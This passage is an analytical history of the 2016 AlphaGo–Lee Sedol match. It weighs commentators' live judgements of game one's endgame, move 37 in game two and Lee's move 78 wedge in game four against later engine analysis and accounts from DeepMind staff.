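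Around the time when, in Yoon's account, Lee seemed close to winning, some people in the building already thought AlphaGo was winning. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched from Google's VIP room with Demis Hassabis and David Silver, and described the scene the same day in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016). Silver had already whispered to him, "It's looking good," when, about three hours into the game, Hassabis passed his iPhone to other Google executives. Chouard gathered from their smiles that they were pretty sure they were winning. The information came from DeepMind's technical team.

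Towards the end, Redmond told the audience that the game was still "very close". Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned at 4.34 p.m. The audience for DeepMind's English stream had peaked three minutes earlier, and those viewers had only the commentators to tell them who was ahead.

Chouard's account is the best evidence for what DeepMind believed during the game, because he saw the reactions before anybody knew the result. He doesn't give the win estimate on the phone, though, and the smiles he describes would fit either 70 or 95 per cent. Silver told him that, judging by the statistics in the technical room, Lee had "pushed AlphaGo to its limits", so the program's advantage may have been modest for part of the game.

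Redmond and Hassabis may not have been contradicting each other. Redmond was describing the size of the lead, while Hassabis knew the probability of winning. A two-point lead with only small moves left is very close, but a program that can count the ending accurately is almost certain to keep it. GBH's *A.I. Program From Google Beats Human World Champ In Game Of Go* (2016) also describes a close match, after which Lee moved stones around the board to see what would have happened if he had played differently. If Redmond made an error, it was letting the audience think "very close" meant that either player might win.

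The same distinction probably explains many of the late "mistakes". One forum poster thought the Korean professionals knew little about how Go programs give up points once they are ahead. The professionals had called some moves mistakes because the moves lost points in one part of the board, but AlphaGo soon recovered the points elsewhere or turned out not to need them. On this reading, the moves lost points without hurting White's chance of winning.

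This is only the most likely reading. Neither Korea Times report gives a move number, so nobody can evaluate "the inexplicable mistakes" with an engine. A strong program can also go wrong late in a game, as KataGo's failures on endgame puzzles show. Lee and Park wrote that many people were already wondering whether AlphaGo's mistakes were real or part of a plan to win the endgame.

### How the professionals explained the result

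After the game, Kim Seong-ryong, one of the official Korean commentators, still considered some of AlphaGo's moves mistakes. Yoon quotes him as saying that AlphaGo "remained coolheaded even after some obvious mistakes", which many top professionals had called critical. In the version Chouard heard, the program had played like a human professional "but with the emotional element carved out". Kim credited AlphaGo's win to its steadiness after these errors. If any of them was critical enough to put AlphaGo in a losing position, Lee must have made a later mistake that let it win.

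Jiang had expected AlphaGo to be excellent in the endgame and had doubted only that it could survive until then. He told Phoenix that it should not have survived, and that it did so because Lee made an uncharacteristic error. Matthews also blamed a mistake by Lee. Anyone who believed that Black had been ahead needed a large error by Lee to explain the loss, and the complicated fight on the right side offered a plausible one.

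Lee may well have made that error. If he lost more points on the right, an engine would show White's lead growing steadily. But if White was already ahead before the fight began, the error only made a bad position worse. Revising the account of the last hour did not correct the larger mistake, which was misjudging the middle game. Too many commentators had judged the whole game by Black's area in the lower left.

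Other professionals revised their opinion of the program instead. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game of Historic “Man vs Machine” Showdown* (2016) quotes Cho Hanseung, a Korean 9-dan, as calling AlphaGo much stronger than it had been against Fan Hui. Two days later, Redmond blamed Lee for underestimating it, and said he had found nothing he would call original in AlphaGo's play in game one, which he thought was "just plainly strong".

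## Move 37 of game two: an unusual move taken for a wrong one

AlphaGo took Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. Towards the end of the first hour it played the best-known move of the match, a stone in a mostly open area on the right side of the board. For a minute or two the English commentators wondered whether the stone was on the wrong point. They were right that hardly any human would have played there, but later engines rate the move highly. The evidence for the common claim that it won the game is poor.

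### Two odd moves before it

Redmond had been curious to see AlphaGo play Black. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the games against Fan Hui had not impressed him, because AlphaGo's opening as Black was too orthodox and simple. He thought Black needed to play faster or more aggressively because White gets komi. AlphaGo did so in game two and put Lee under pressure from the start.

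Two of AlphaGo's early moves broke professional habits. Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, described them the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). Professionals playing Black would first extend at the bottom of the board, adding a stone along the edge to give their group there room to live. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top instead. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut between two enemy stones. The opponent normally answers by connecting them, which removes a weakness that might have been useful later, so players tend to save a peep until they need it. Kierulf wrote that this one usually comes much later in the game, and never before the extension at the bottom.

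He thought AlphaGo made these moves work by adding move 29 and then move 37. He already knew that AlphaGo had won, and a winner's odd moves easily look like parts of a plan. A viewer's comment under *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a recorded review of the game by Redmond and Garlock, gives a better reason for the peep. The viewer suggested that older masters disliked it because they had only considered it with the extension already in place. The extension makes Black's group strong enough that the peep gains too little to justify fixing White's weakness, but without the extension the group needs the help more. This is only one viewer's guess, but it would explain how a sound habit could lead players to misjudge a position they never reached because of that habit.

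### The shoulder hit

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally from an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The opponent often replies by pushing along underneath. The two players then build parallel rows of stones, and the opponent takes territory at the edge while the player who made the shoulder hit gains strength towards the centre.

The amount of territory given up in this trade depends on how far from the edge it happens. Each stone in the lower row secures the points beneath it, roughly two if the row runs along the third line and three if it runs along the fourth. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* quotes a saying among players that the fourth line brings influence, the third line brings territory and the second line brings only defeat. Pressing an opponent along the fourth line therefore seems to give away too much, because the opponent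 gets territory from a line that is supposed to bring influence.

David Silver said in a 2020 interview that players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, quotes him. Lee had a single white stone on the fourth line on the right side. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit against it at P10, on the fifth line from the edge and diagonally below the stone as the audience saw the board. This left some of AlphaGo's stones in the lower half of the board without support.

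Laying out variations helped little in judging this move. In a forum discussion titled *what was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer explained that the move involves no critical tactics. Strong players can easily see the plausible continuations and the resulting shapes, but they find it hard to judge whether those shapes will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. Redmond could show his audience what was likely to happen on the right side, but he could not prove with any sequence on the demonstration board that the result was good for Black.

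### The first few minutes

The commentary on the move begins with an "ooh". *Interfacing AlphaGo* (Sormani, 2023) analyses the experts' talk in the broadcast video from that sound onwards. Conversation analysts call such a sound a news-receipt token, which speakers use to show that they have just learned something new. The "ooh" expresses surprise, but the speaker has not yet judged whether the move is good.

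Redmond then copied the move onto the demonstration board. According to one contributor to *what was so great about move 37*, he put the stone on the fifth line and then moved it somewhere else, apparently because he thought whoever was entering the moves had misclicked. This fits what Regan understood while watching live.

Redmond called move 37 very surprising. Garlock chuckled and said, "I thought it was a mistake." Some later accounts give that line to Redmond, including letranconghung's *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, which also wrongly puts the stone at K10, the exact centre of the board. The press report from Seoul that made the exchange famous names neither man, but it attributes the first remark to a commentator who was a very talented Go player and the second to "the other". The talented player must be Redmond, the professional of the two, so the line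 is Garlock's. Kim Myungwan and Andrew Jackson were not yet on the air, or had only just started.

Garlock was reporting a first impression that he had already given up. Given what Redmond had just done with the stone, Garlock probably meant that somebody had put it on the wrong point. His remark is often used to show that an expert condemned move 37, but it was not a 9-dan's considered judgment of the move.

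It was reasonable to suspect that the stone had been misplaced. Suppose that the people relaying the moves misplaced one stone in a thousand, and that a quarter of the misplaced stones meant for the point next to P10 landed on P10. If AlphaGo had chosen that neighboring point, the chance of a stone appearing on P10 by accident would be one in 4,000. DeepMind later found that AlphaGo's own network put the chance of a human choosing P10 at about one in 10,000. With these invented slip rates, an accident would be two and a half times as likely as a deliberate move by a player who chose moves as people do. AlphaGo didn't choose moves that way, and checking the real board quickly settled the question.

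Lee was away from the board for part of this time, and Redmond guessed on air that he had gone to wash his face. Lee then took nearly 15 minutes to reply, about an eighth of his two hours. Fan Hui, who was in the building, also found the move odd at first. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He told a reporter that he had never seen a human play it, and called it beautiful several times. Fan had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers, so he was better prepared for the move than Redmond but less independent.

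People inside DeepMind were just as puzzled. In the London office, Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the match to his colleagues. One of them, Marc Lanctot, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback and paused, then spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move. The group remained unsure of AlphaGo's plan for the next hour or two. Lanctot wrote this about ten years later, and he says he only grasped how unexpected the move was when he saw the public reaction. But his account does not obviously flatter DeepMind, since it describes the company's own expert as baffled.

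According to the contributor who described Redmond moving the stone, Redmond and other commentators first took the move for a misclick, then didn't understand it, then said it was known to be bad, and finally were grudgingly surprised. Only the third reaction is a judgement of the move's quality, and the contributor doesn't say whose it was. The contributor was also summarising from memory, years later, to make a point about experts. On the English stream at least, the commentators seem to have been far more bewildered than critical.

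### The report that Gu Li laughed

The harshest verdict attributed to a professional is much less certain. After game two ended, a user of the forum Life in 19x19 mentioned seeing comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. They had supposedly called it a "4-5p level move", meaning one that a 4-dan or 5-dan professional might play. The user had heard that AlphaGo played a shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line, and asked, "Is this the one?" The post was in the game-two sequel to Charlie's thread about the first game.

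Nobody in the thread confirmed the rumour. Another user replied that Gu Li and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism of that move. This reply treated the question as fact, and the story has been easy to repeat since. An archived copy of the thread dates the question to 10 March, the day of the game, so the rumour at least began while people could still remember the broadcast.

If Gu Li did say it, and about move 37, he was wrong to laugh. But the phrase is milder than the laughter. It suggests an inferior choice that a weaker professional might make, not an elementary error, which 4-dan and 5-dan professionals don't usually make. Supposedly no human would play move 37, which is one more reason to doubt that the phrase referred to it. The essay in Wenhui Bao that complained about jeering on Chinese streams during game one makes such a scene plausible, though it did not accuse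 Gu Li.

Gu Li later had time to reconsider while working with Fan on the September commentaries. When they appeared, Garlock quoted Fan as saying that AlphaGo was "unconstrained by human biases" and had invigorated the game with creative new strategies. Fan was praising AlphaGo's play in general, and the quote appeared in a publication by AlphaGo's maker.

Lee, who had to answer the move, did not call it bad. At the press conference he said there was "not a moment where I thought AlphaGo's moves were unreasonable", as Motherboard reported. He also said he had never felt ahead. A player who has just lost has some reason to describe the opponent's game as nearly perfect, but after losing game one the day before, Lee had blamed his own opening.

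### What the studies of the recording found

Sormani is mainly interested in how a move computed by a program became something an audience could see and react to. A person had to place the stone on the board, a camera had to show it, and the commentators had to recognise and copy it. Sormani calls this interfacing work and argues that press reports of AlphaGo's "superhuman intelligence" depended on it but left it out.

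For most of the match, the people who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board got little attention. When a move made no sense, the commentators immediately suspected a misplaced stone. Viewers also looked for signs of confidence or doubt in Aja Huang, although he was only carrying out AlphaGo's instructions. In the game-two thread, one imagined him realising halfway through a game that he had put a stone in the wrong place, and another admired his poker face after moves such as the shoulder hit. A third had heard privately from a few professionals that Huang could distract Lee because his manner didn't match the position. This user wrote that in game one Huang had smacked down a stone with great excitement although the move was not a good one, but someone else in the thread thought it was.

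*Just what are we doing when we're describing AI?* (Mair, Brooker and colleagues, 2021) examines the layers of commentary that built up around move 37 and the trouble people had describing it. It starts from the "commentator machine" that the sociologist Harvey Sacks imagined in 1963. One part does a job while another describes the job aloud, and an onlooker has to work out how the words and the actions fit together. AlphaGo had no part that explained what it was doing, so other people described its play and changed their descriptions as they learned more.

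During the game, the commentators talked about surprise and error. That evening Fan called the move beautiful, and the next day Redmond gave a probability for it. By 2020 Silver was citing it as a clear example of computer creativity. These descriptions changed although AlphaGo's basis for choosing the move did not. The recording of the first few minutes after the move is therefore the best evidence of how it struck an expert, but the later descriptions are better evidence of whether it was good.

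### One in ten thousand

On the rest day after game two, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had found in the files that the chance of AlphaGo playing the move was "something like one in ten thousand". Redmond admitted that he still didn't really understand the mechanics. The figure has become famous, and people often treat it as a measure of genius.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* correctly describes the probability for move 37 as AlphaGo's calculation of the chance that a human player would make the same move. It came from the policy network, which had first learned from human games. The network could not have counted how often people played P10 in this position, because almost no middle-game position occurs twice, so it extrapolated from similar ones.

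That probability is still remarkably low. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points, so someone choosing at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate for a strong amateur was about thirty times lower. But the network would also give tiny probabilities to many terrible moves, such as a useless stone in a corner, so a low probability doesn't show whether a move is brilliant or bad. The estimate in effect matched Redmond's view that people don't play like this, but neither had yet shown whether the move was good.

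AlphaGo played the move because its search did not have to accept the network's first impression. The search picks moves by their value of Q + u, the average result so far plus a bonus. In the full formula that Silver and colleagues published in 2016, the bonus is

u = c × P × √T / (1 + N).

As before, P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the total number of continuations the search has run from the position, and c is a constant. Because T keeps growing, so does the bonus of a move the search has never tried.

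Suppose that c is 5 and that a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The usual move has P = 0.4 and Q = 0.04, or a 52 per cent chance of winning, and receives three quarters of all continuations. The unusual move has P = 0.0001, and its Q is 0 until the search tries it. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out all the other moves.

| Continuations so far | Q + u for the usual move | Q + u for the unusual move |
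|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.124 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 16,000 | 0.061 | 0.063 |

After roughly 15,000 continuations, the unusual move's total passes the usual move's, and the search tries it for the first time. If the result is poor, Q falls below zero and the search does not try the move again for a long time. If the result is 0.10, equal to a 55 per cent chance of winning, the search tries the move repeatedly, because its Q is now higher than the usual move's total. By 30,000 continuations it has more visits than the usual move, and AlphaGo plays it. A program that stopped after 10,000 would have played the usual move without trying the unusual one.

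Redmond said the move was on the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of the variations moved it up to first choice. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, drew the same conclusion from the published AlphaGo paper: the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome such a low probability. She argued that this value probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play, since the quick play-outs to the end of the game imitated human moves.

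Bailey also thought that AlphaGo could easily have chosen another move. The quick play-outs involve chance, and a second copy of AlphaGo trained from scratch might never have learned to value such moves. She found nothing in the paper to show that the search tries every legal move at least once. The growing bonus means that it would eventually try each of them, but AlphaGo was playing against a clock, so move 37 may have depended on the program having enough time to search.

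Modern engines find the move much more easily. KataGo's main developer reported in *what was so great about move 37* that the policy network of a recent version gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its network estimates which move a strong engine would choose, whereas AlphaGo's estimated which move a person would choose. The developer concludes that the move is intuitive and doesn't take deep search to find. This doesn't contradict Bailey, because AlphaGo already judged who was winning better than humans did, but its sense of where to look still came from humans, and search let its judgment of the position correct that.

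### Did the move win the game?

Silver said in a 2020 interview that move 37 created a beautiful pattern in the centre, which "ended up winning the game". On the day of the game, Kierulf noted more modestly that Black ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Black's net gain was smaller, because White got territory on the right side from the same exchange and a Black move elsewhere would also have been worth something.

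Engine analysis doesn't show a turning point at move 37. According to KataGo's main developer, the evaluation of the position hardly changes through that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about equally good. Another contributor to the same discussion had found that KataGo rates Lee's move 38 as the best answer, and move 37 itself as very good but not optimal. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis by an earlier version of KataGo, found that the engine would exchange one other pair of moves first and then play exactly where AlphaGo did.

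These results differ slightly on whether move 37 was the best move or only close to it, as expected when different versions of an engine compare nearly equal moves. They consistently show that the move lost little or nothing. They also rule out the strong version of the legend, that move 37 won the game by itself. It cannot have done so if White answered correctly and the evaluation stayed level.

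Redmond gave a similar account on the rest day. He thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, when AlphaGo subtly built up an advantage after Lee played a few slack moves. The American Go E-Journal quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point of the 211-move game. By contrast, according to a forum user, Kim Myungwan was saying around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps not starting a ko at the top.

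The fighting in the lower left may have mattered more than move 37. Redmond and Garlock reviewed the game again on 17 May 2020, and the recording came out in June (*AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol Game 2, revisited, plus AlphaGo vs. The World*, American Go E-Journal, 2020). A viewer who commented on it remembered that Takao Shinji, a Japanese 9-dan, had said on a Japanese channel at the time that the fight was clearly good for White, who had secured his stones at the bottom. Takao found it hard to see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve. The viewer had agreed, thinking that Black had taken on a heavy group, one that is a burden to defend, for almost no gain. Redmond's explanation convinced the viewer that Black was better off, because Black could squeeze White's stones from the centre.

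According to the same comment, Lee's first regret when he went over the game was playing E5 instead of F4 in that fight. This is a viewer's recollection, not Lee's own account, but it includes a specific move and alternative, which the legend of move 37 does not. Takao understood the sequence but was wrong about which player had gained from it, which looks like a more serious misjudgement than anything Redmond said about the shoulder hit.

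Two viewers of the review also remembered a remark by Kim about a different black move, at D14 on the left side. In one version he said that if AlphaGo knew this was working, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. In the other he said that if the move was good, the program was stronger than he was. Kim could not tell whether the move was good, and he did not guess.

### How new was it?

On the evening of the game, a contributor to the game-two thread compared move 37 with the play of Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9-dan famous for building huge frameworks in the centre, and thought he would approve of AlphaGo's shoulder hit. Takemiya had played moves on the sixth line that left his opponent with territory on the fourth. He had also answered a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner, with one on the 5-5 point.

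That weakens Silver's claim that AlphaGo broke every rule players learn. Professionals knew that it could be right to press an opponent down from that high, and Takemiya had built a famous style around the idea. But he did it when he had a large centre to gain. The commentators did not think Black had one in game two, and they were surprised to see the idea in this position and at this stage of the game. KataGo's main developer makes a similar point in *what was so great about move 37*, arguing that the move lies on a continuum with those human experts find, and that a top professional might come up with something similar that most strong amateurs would never consider.

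Silver added in 2020 that players now think a fifth-line shoulder hit is reasonable. Human play has moved closer to that of the engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports how often an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose the same move as the human in games from the last 300 years. The agreement has risen steeply since 2017, when such an engine became available to the public. This measure covers all kinds of moves, so it does not show that fifth-line shoulder hits became common.

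Other discoveries seem to have changed professional play more than move 37 did. KataGo's main developer says that strong engines have since produced surprises with a much bigger effect, and that standard opening patterns in particular have changed a great deal. One example is the early invasion at the 3-3 point. DeepMind reported in 2017 that it had caused a great stir among professionals and that at least one had already tried AlphaGo's version in an official game. Any player can copy that invasion because it begins in an ordinary corner, whereas move 37 depended on the whole board. The developer doubts that anyone could explain move 37 in a way that would help a player find a similar move.

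## Game four: a real mistake by AlphaGo and a winning move that may not have worked

Lee Sedol won the fourth game in Seoul, on 13 March 2016, after placing a stone inside AlphaGo's framework in the centre. Professionals praised the stone, move 78, as a stroke of genius, but by the next day Redmond had concluded that it should have failed. AlphaGo had answered it badly, and the program's estimate of its chance of winning did not fall until eight moves later.

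### Lee's plan and the position at move 78

AlphaGo had Black, and the first 11 moves were the same as in game two, according to the British Go Association. AlphaGo then built a large framework while Lee took territory elsewhere. Players call this strategy for White *amashi*, in which White takes territory early, lets Black build, and then invades the framework or cuts it down. Redmond associated it with Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese player whose stones were almost impossible to kill. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports Redmond's view that Lee had been trying the strategy since game two and that it finally worked in game four. Unlike Shuwa, Lee kept taking territory and invaded only at the last minute.

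At the press conference, Lee said that gaining anything from the invasion had been harder than he expected, and that he had begun to think he would lose again. He could see no move other than 78, however hard he looked. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread apetresc (2016) began just after the game, contains his remarks in Korean and English.

Players name each point on the board by a letter for its column, leaving out I, and a number for its row, so the centre is K10. In the diagram in the thread's opening post, Black has stones at K11 and M11. Lee played on the empty point between them, L11. Players call this move a wedge. If Black responded badly, White's stones in the centre could escape.

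AlphaGo answered the wedge, move 78, at K10, diagonally below Lee's stone. White's stones in the centre eventually broke out, and Black lost much of the framework's potential territory. Most of the later argument about whether move 78 worked is about a different reply, L10, directly below Lee's stone, which would have threatened to capture it on the next move.

### Commentators who found the move first

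At least one commentator had thought of the wedge before Lee played it. A viewer in daal's thread, who compared the moment on three broadcasts, reported that Kim Myungwan had tried the same move on the American stream, and that the 8-dan on Baduk TV had shown a similar variation and then seemed surprised when Lee played it. The viewer doesn't say what that variation was, so the evidence that Kim foresaw the wedge is stronger. Redmond had not anticipated the move, according to a poster in apetresc's thread. He had taken AlphaGo's previous move, Black 77, as an attempt to simplify the game.

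Kim also seems to have judged the wedge correctly. Several viewers of his broadcast reported that he could not make it work for White if Black answered at L10. The viewer who compared the broadcasts was amused by Kim's reaction when AlphaGo answered wrongly, which suggests that Kim recognised the error immediately. This was the best live judgement of the game. Kim could not see AlphaGo's estimate, and he was contradicting a program that had just beaten Lee three times in a row.

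Other professionals missed L10. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan who wrote commentaries for the website Go Game Guru, said he had not seen it during the game. This puzzled Uberdude, the amateur 4-dan who had followed game one on the same forum, because a direct threat to capture is one of the first things a player looks at. Another poster suggested that An might have seen the move and dismissed it. Solomon, a strong amateur posting in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, linked recordings of Gu Li's and Ke Jie's streams and noted that neither of them discussed L10. Somebody at the press conference had mentioned that Gu Li called the wedge a divine move, or something similar.

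One poster reasoned that Gu Li would hardly have used such a word for a move that failed against the best reply. This assumed that Gu Li had checked the best reply, and his stream apparently showed no sign that he had. Another poster argued, soundly, that AlphaGo must have misread the position because it doesn't get nervous.

### AlphaGo's estimate from move 78 to move 87

AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's move a probability of one in ten thousand, according to Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. DeepMind's programmers had found the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game two.

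The one-in-ten-thousand figure was a poor guide to which moves professionals would consider. Kim tried L11 on his board, and a second commentator showed something similar shortly before Lee played it, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the move were really that unlikely. The comparison is rough, because trying a move in a variation is easier than choosing it in a game. But a wedge is a standard technique, and one poster in the thread called this one ordinary and basic, though another replied that Black's stone at M11 made it less ordinary than it looked. The policy network had learned from the games of strong amateurs, who might often miss such a move in a crowded position.

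AlphaGo's search had time in game two to find that its own unlikely move was good, but in game four the unlikely move was its opponent's, and AlphaGo had probably searched few of the positions that follow L11.

Uberdude added that the program could reuse its analysis from earlier turns. When an opponent plays an expected move, the program has already searched many continuations from that position and can build on them. After an unexpected move, it has to start almost from nothing. AlphaGo still took its usual minute or so over move 79, according to a chart of thinking times that another poster linked. A professional surprised by a move normally stops to look for what they missed.

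More time might not have been enough, because AlphaGo also misjudged the position. Hassabis tweeted during the game that the mistake was on move 79 but that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87". He explained that by words such as "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network. According to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he said the estimate was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" on move 87.

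An estimate of 70 per cent at move 79 was not necessarily too high. If Black could refute the wedge at L10, Black was still well placed when AlphaGo chose its reply. The estimate became plainly wrong only after AlphaGo played K10, and it stayed high while both players made several more moves in the centre. Playing K10 could not lower the estimate because AlphaGo had chosen the move itself.

Hassabis's correction of his own wording also matters because the drop in AlphaGo's estimate at move 87 shows when the search first reached positions that the value network rated as bad, not when AlphaGo made its mistake. Someone who had only a graph of the estimate would look for the error at move 87 and find a bad move there, but the decisive one came eight moves earlier.

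DeepMind did not know exactly what had gone wrong. David Silver said in the company's statement, reproduced by beSUCCESS, that AlphaGo learns from self-play, so it is hard to say "when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". Maddison thought it was also hard to tell which of AlphaGo's weaknesses had led to the loss. Fan, who had studied the program's data, wrote in his commentary on game five that AlphaGo had been "confused" in game four.

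### The moves that really were bad

The strangest-looking moves came after the mistake. Yoon writes in *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable* that commentators found move 87, which AlphaGo played near the right edge, "difficult to understand". Song Taegon, commentating in Korean, objected that AlphaGo was giving up its own territory while letting Lee expand his, and said this "can be the starting point of AlphaGo's self-destruction". AlphaGo later played in the bottom left corner without reinforcing the centre.

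Song's wording suggests that he was speaking before the result was known, and he was right that AlphaGo was collapsing. But he put the start of the collapse too late, at least in the remark that Yoon quotes. Move 87 looked wrong, but move 79, at K10, was a plausible shape on the center point of the board, close to the fighting, and a commentator who had not found L10 had no reason to question it. An odd-looking move in game two had turned out to be good, whereas the most damaging move in game four attracted less attention than the odd ones that followed it.

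Some commentators were less certain than Song. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, The Verge's report on the game, describes commentators wondering whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies. Their doubt was reasonable after Lee's three defeats. AlphaGo had won game one despite its "inexplicable" late moves, and commentators could not easily rule out from the board alone that it was safely ahead again.

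The evidence that these moves were bad is much stronger than it was for the "mistakes" of game one. AlphaGo lost the game, and its own estimate of its chance of winning had already dropped, so it was not giving up points to protect a lead. The British Go Association says the strange moves lost points, and Hassabis told the press conference that the team would return to London to work out why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes.

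AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it also had no reason to keep a defeat small, which helps explain why it played like this. 9to5Google explained that a program in trouble is pushed towards moves that turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one correct answer. Suppose that Black is behind and a sound move wins in 10 per cent of the search's continuations. A threat that White can meet in only one way wins in 15 per cent, because White misses the answer in that share of them, so the search chooses the threat. If the real opponent answers correctly, the threat is gone and Black may have lost a few points as well. On the next turn the sound moves have even lower winning rates, and the search may choose another threat.

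This explanation is incomplete. As Irpan noted, AlphaGo tested its moves against an opponent that played like itself, and such an opponent should find most of the answers that Lee found. The very fast play-outs that AlphaGo used to finish each continuation may explain the rest, since they chose moves much less carefully and would let some bad threats succeed. Whatever the cause, the search allowed for the possibility that a 9-dan professional would miss an obvious reply.

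Lee saw the replies. Yoon reports that he had entered overtime two hours and 53 minutes into the game and played safe moves from then on. Song noticed that AlphaGo returned to normal play after its odd moves, which he thought a human would struggle to do under such pressure. He also said that any professional reviewing a game like this between two people would call Lee's lead irreversible. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

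### Whether the wedge worked

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Garlock writes that after many hours reviewing the game with the AlphaGo team that night and the next morning, Redmond was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", although it had somehow prompted a fatal mistake. The team was still trying to understand AlphaGo's error.

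Other professionals reached the same conclusion. An Younggil, who had missed L10 live, later published it as Black's strongest answer. In a video analysis, Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan, looked for a good continuation for White after L10 and found none. Cho Hyeyeon wrote on Facebook that the wedge did not work, even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

The refutation takes several accurate moves, as the lines posted in apetresc's thread show. In An's version, Black begins at L10 and White cuts in from the other side at J11. Black captures space with J10, White pushes at G11, Black blocks at F10, and White plays K12 to threaten an escape. Black then has to defend quietly at G10, which An marked as the critical move because it protects against a cut higher up on the board.

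An amateur in the thread had already found three continuations of almost the same sequence. In one White escaped, in another White escaped through a ko, and in the third Black failed. After watching Zhang's video, the amateur noticed G10 and added a fourth diagram in which White still faced a hard fight. Whether the wedge seemed to work depended on one quiet move, Black's fourth in the sequence.

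White might still have gained something from the wedge against the best defence. The first poster asked whether White could do better than a ko, which Lee would probably have lost because Black had many threats. Another poster passed on an analysis in which White stops trying to save everything and instead takes about ten points off Black's territory at the top, keeps the initiative, and gains about 15 points on the right. The analyst thought this somewhat difficult for Lee but close enough for the game to go on. A third poster had heard from Lee Hajin, Kim's partner on the American stream that day, that the wedge would have worked if Lee Sedol had played it before an earlier cut. That poster had not seen the moves, so the claim is unconfirmed.

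Later engines support the sceptics. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps Black comfortably ahead in the play that follows move 78, though the brief review gives no margin in points. According to a Wikipedia article that O'Reilly reproduces, Aja Huang said in June 2016 that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep Black's advantage after move 78. KataGo's analysis is stronger evidence, because its developers had no part in the match and nothing to gain from how AlphaGo's defeat looked. Together with the professionals' analysis, this makes it very likely that Black was winning after move 78 and that move 79 lost the game.

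### Correct moves and effective moves

Redmond's two verdicts are compatible. On Sunday he described what move 78 had done in the game, where it certainly worked against the replies AlphaGo made. On Monday he described what it would have done against the best defence, which determines whether a move is correct.

The refutation at L10 shows that White was losing after move 78, but not that the move was a mistake, because White may have been losing whatever Lee played. When every move loses against perfect play, the best a player can do is choose the one most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake.

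| | Quiet move | Wedge |
|---|---|---|
| Result if Black answers perfectly | White loses by four points | White loses by six points |
| Chance that Black goes wrong and loses | 5% | 30% |

The wedge loses two points with perfect play but makes White six times as likely to win. An engine that reports only point loss would count it as a small mistake, although losing by four points instead of six would not have helped Lee. It isn't clear whether the real move 78 lost any points, since AI Sensei's review doesn't compare it with White's other possible moves.

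Players have an unflattering term, *hamete* or trick play, for a move that relies on the opponent's error. Solomon first called the wedge a brilliant trick and "the strongest bluff", and compared it with Lee's move 125 in game three, which Lee lost and which had also needed a mistake from AlphaGo. Solomon then withdrew the comparison with trick plays. A player who sets a trap in the opening passes up a sound move in the hope of a bigger gain, whereas Lee was playing what seemed to be his best move anyway. This fits Lee's statement at the press conference that he could find nothing else and was puzzled by all the praise.

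The praise for move 78 partly reflected who was giving it. One poster noticed that Hassabis blamed AlphaGo's move 79 during the game but afterwards talked mostly about the brilliance of move 78, and suspected this was good public relations. IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016) reports that Hassabis tweeted after the game that Lee had been "too good for us today" and had pressured AlphaGo into a mistake. Another poster found "pressured" an odd word for a program that feels no pressure. Hassabis's earlier, blunter tweet about move 79 agrees better with engine analysis.

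Lee gave himself less credit for the win. He told reporters that day that AlphaGo seemed to have more trouble with Black than with White, and that it had shown "some kind of bug" when it met unexpected positions. When he retired in 2019, he again attributed the win to a bug. The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019) quotes him as saying that his move "was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly". Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* has a longer version of the remark, in which he says that the same kind of bug still occurred in Fine Art, a strong Chinese program.

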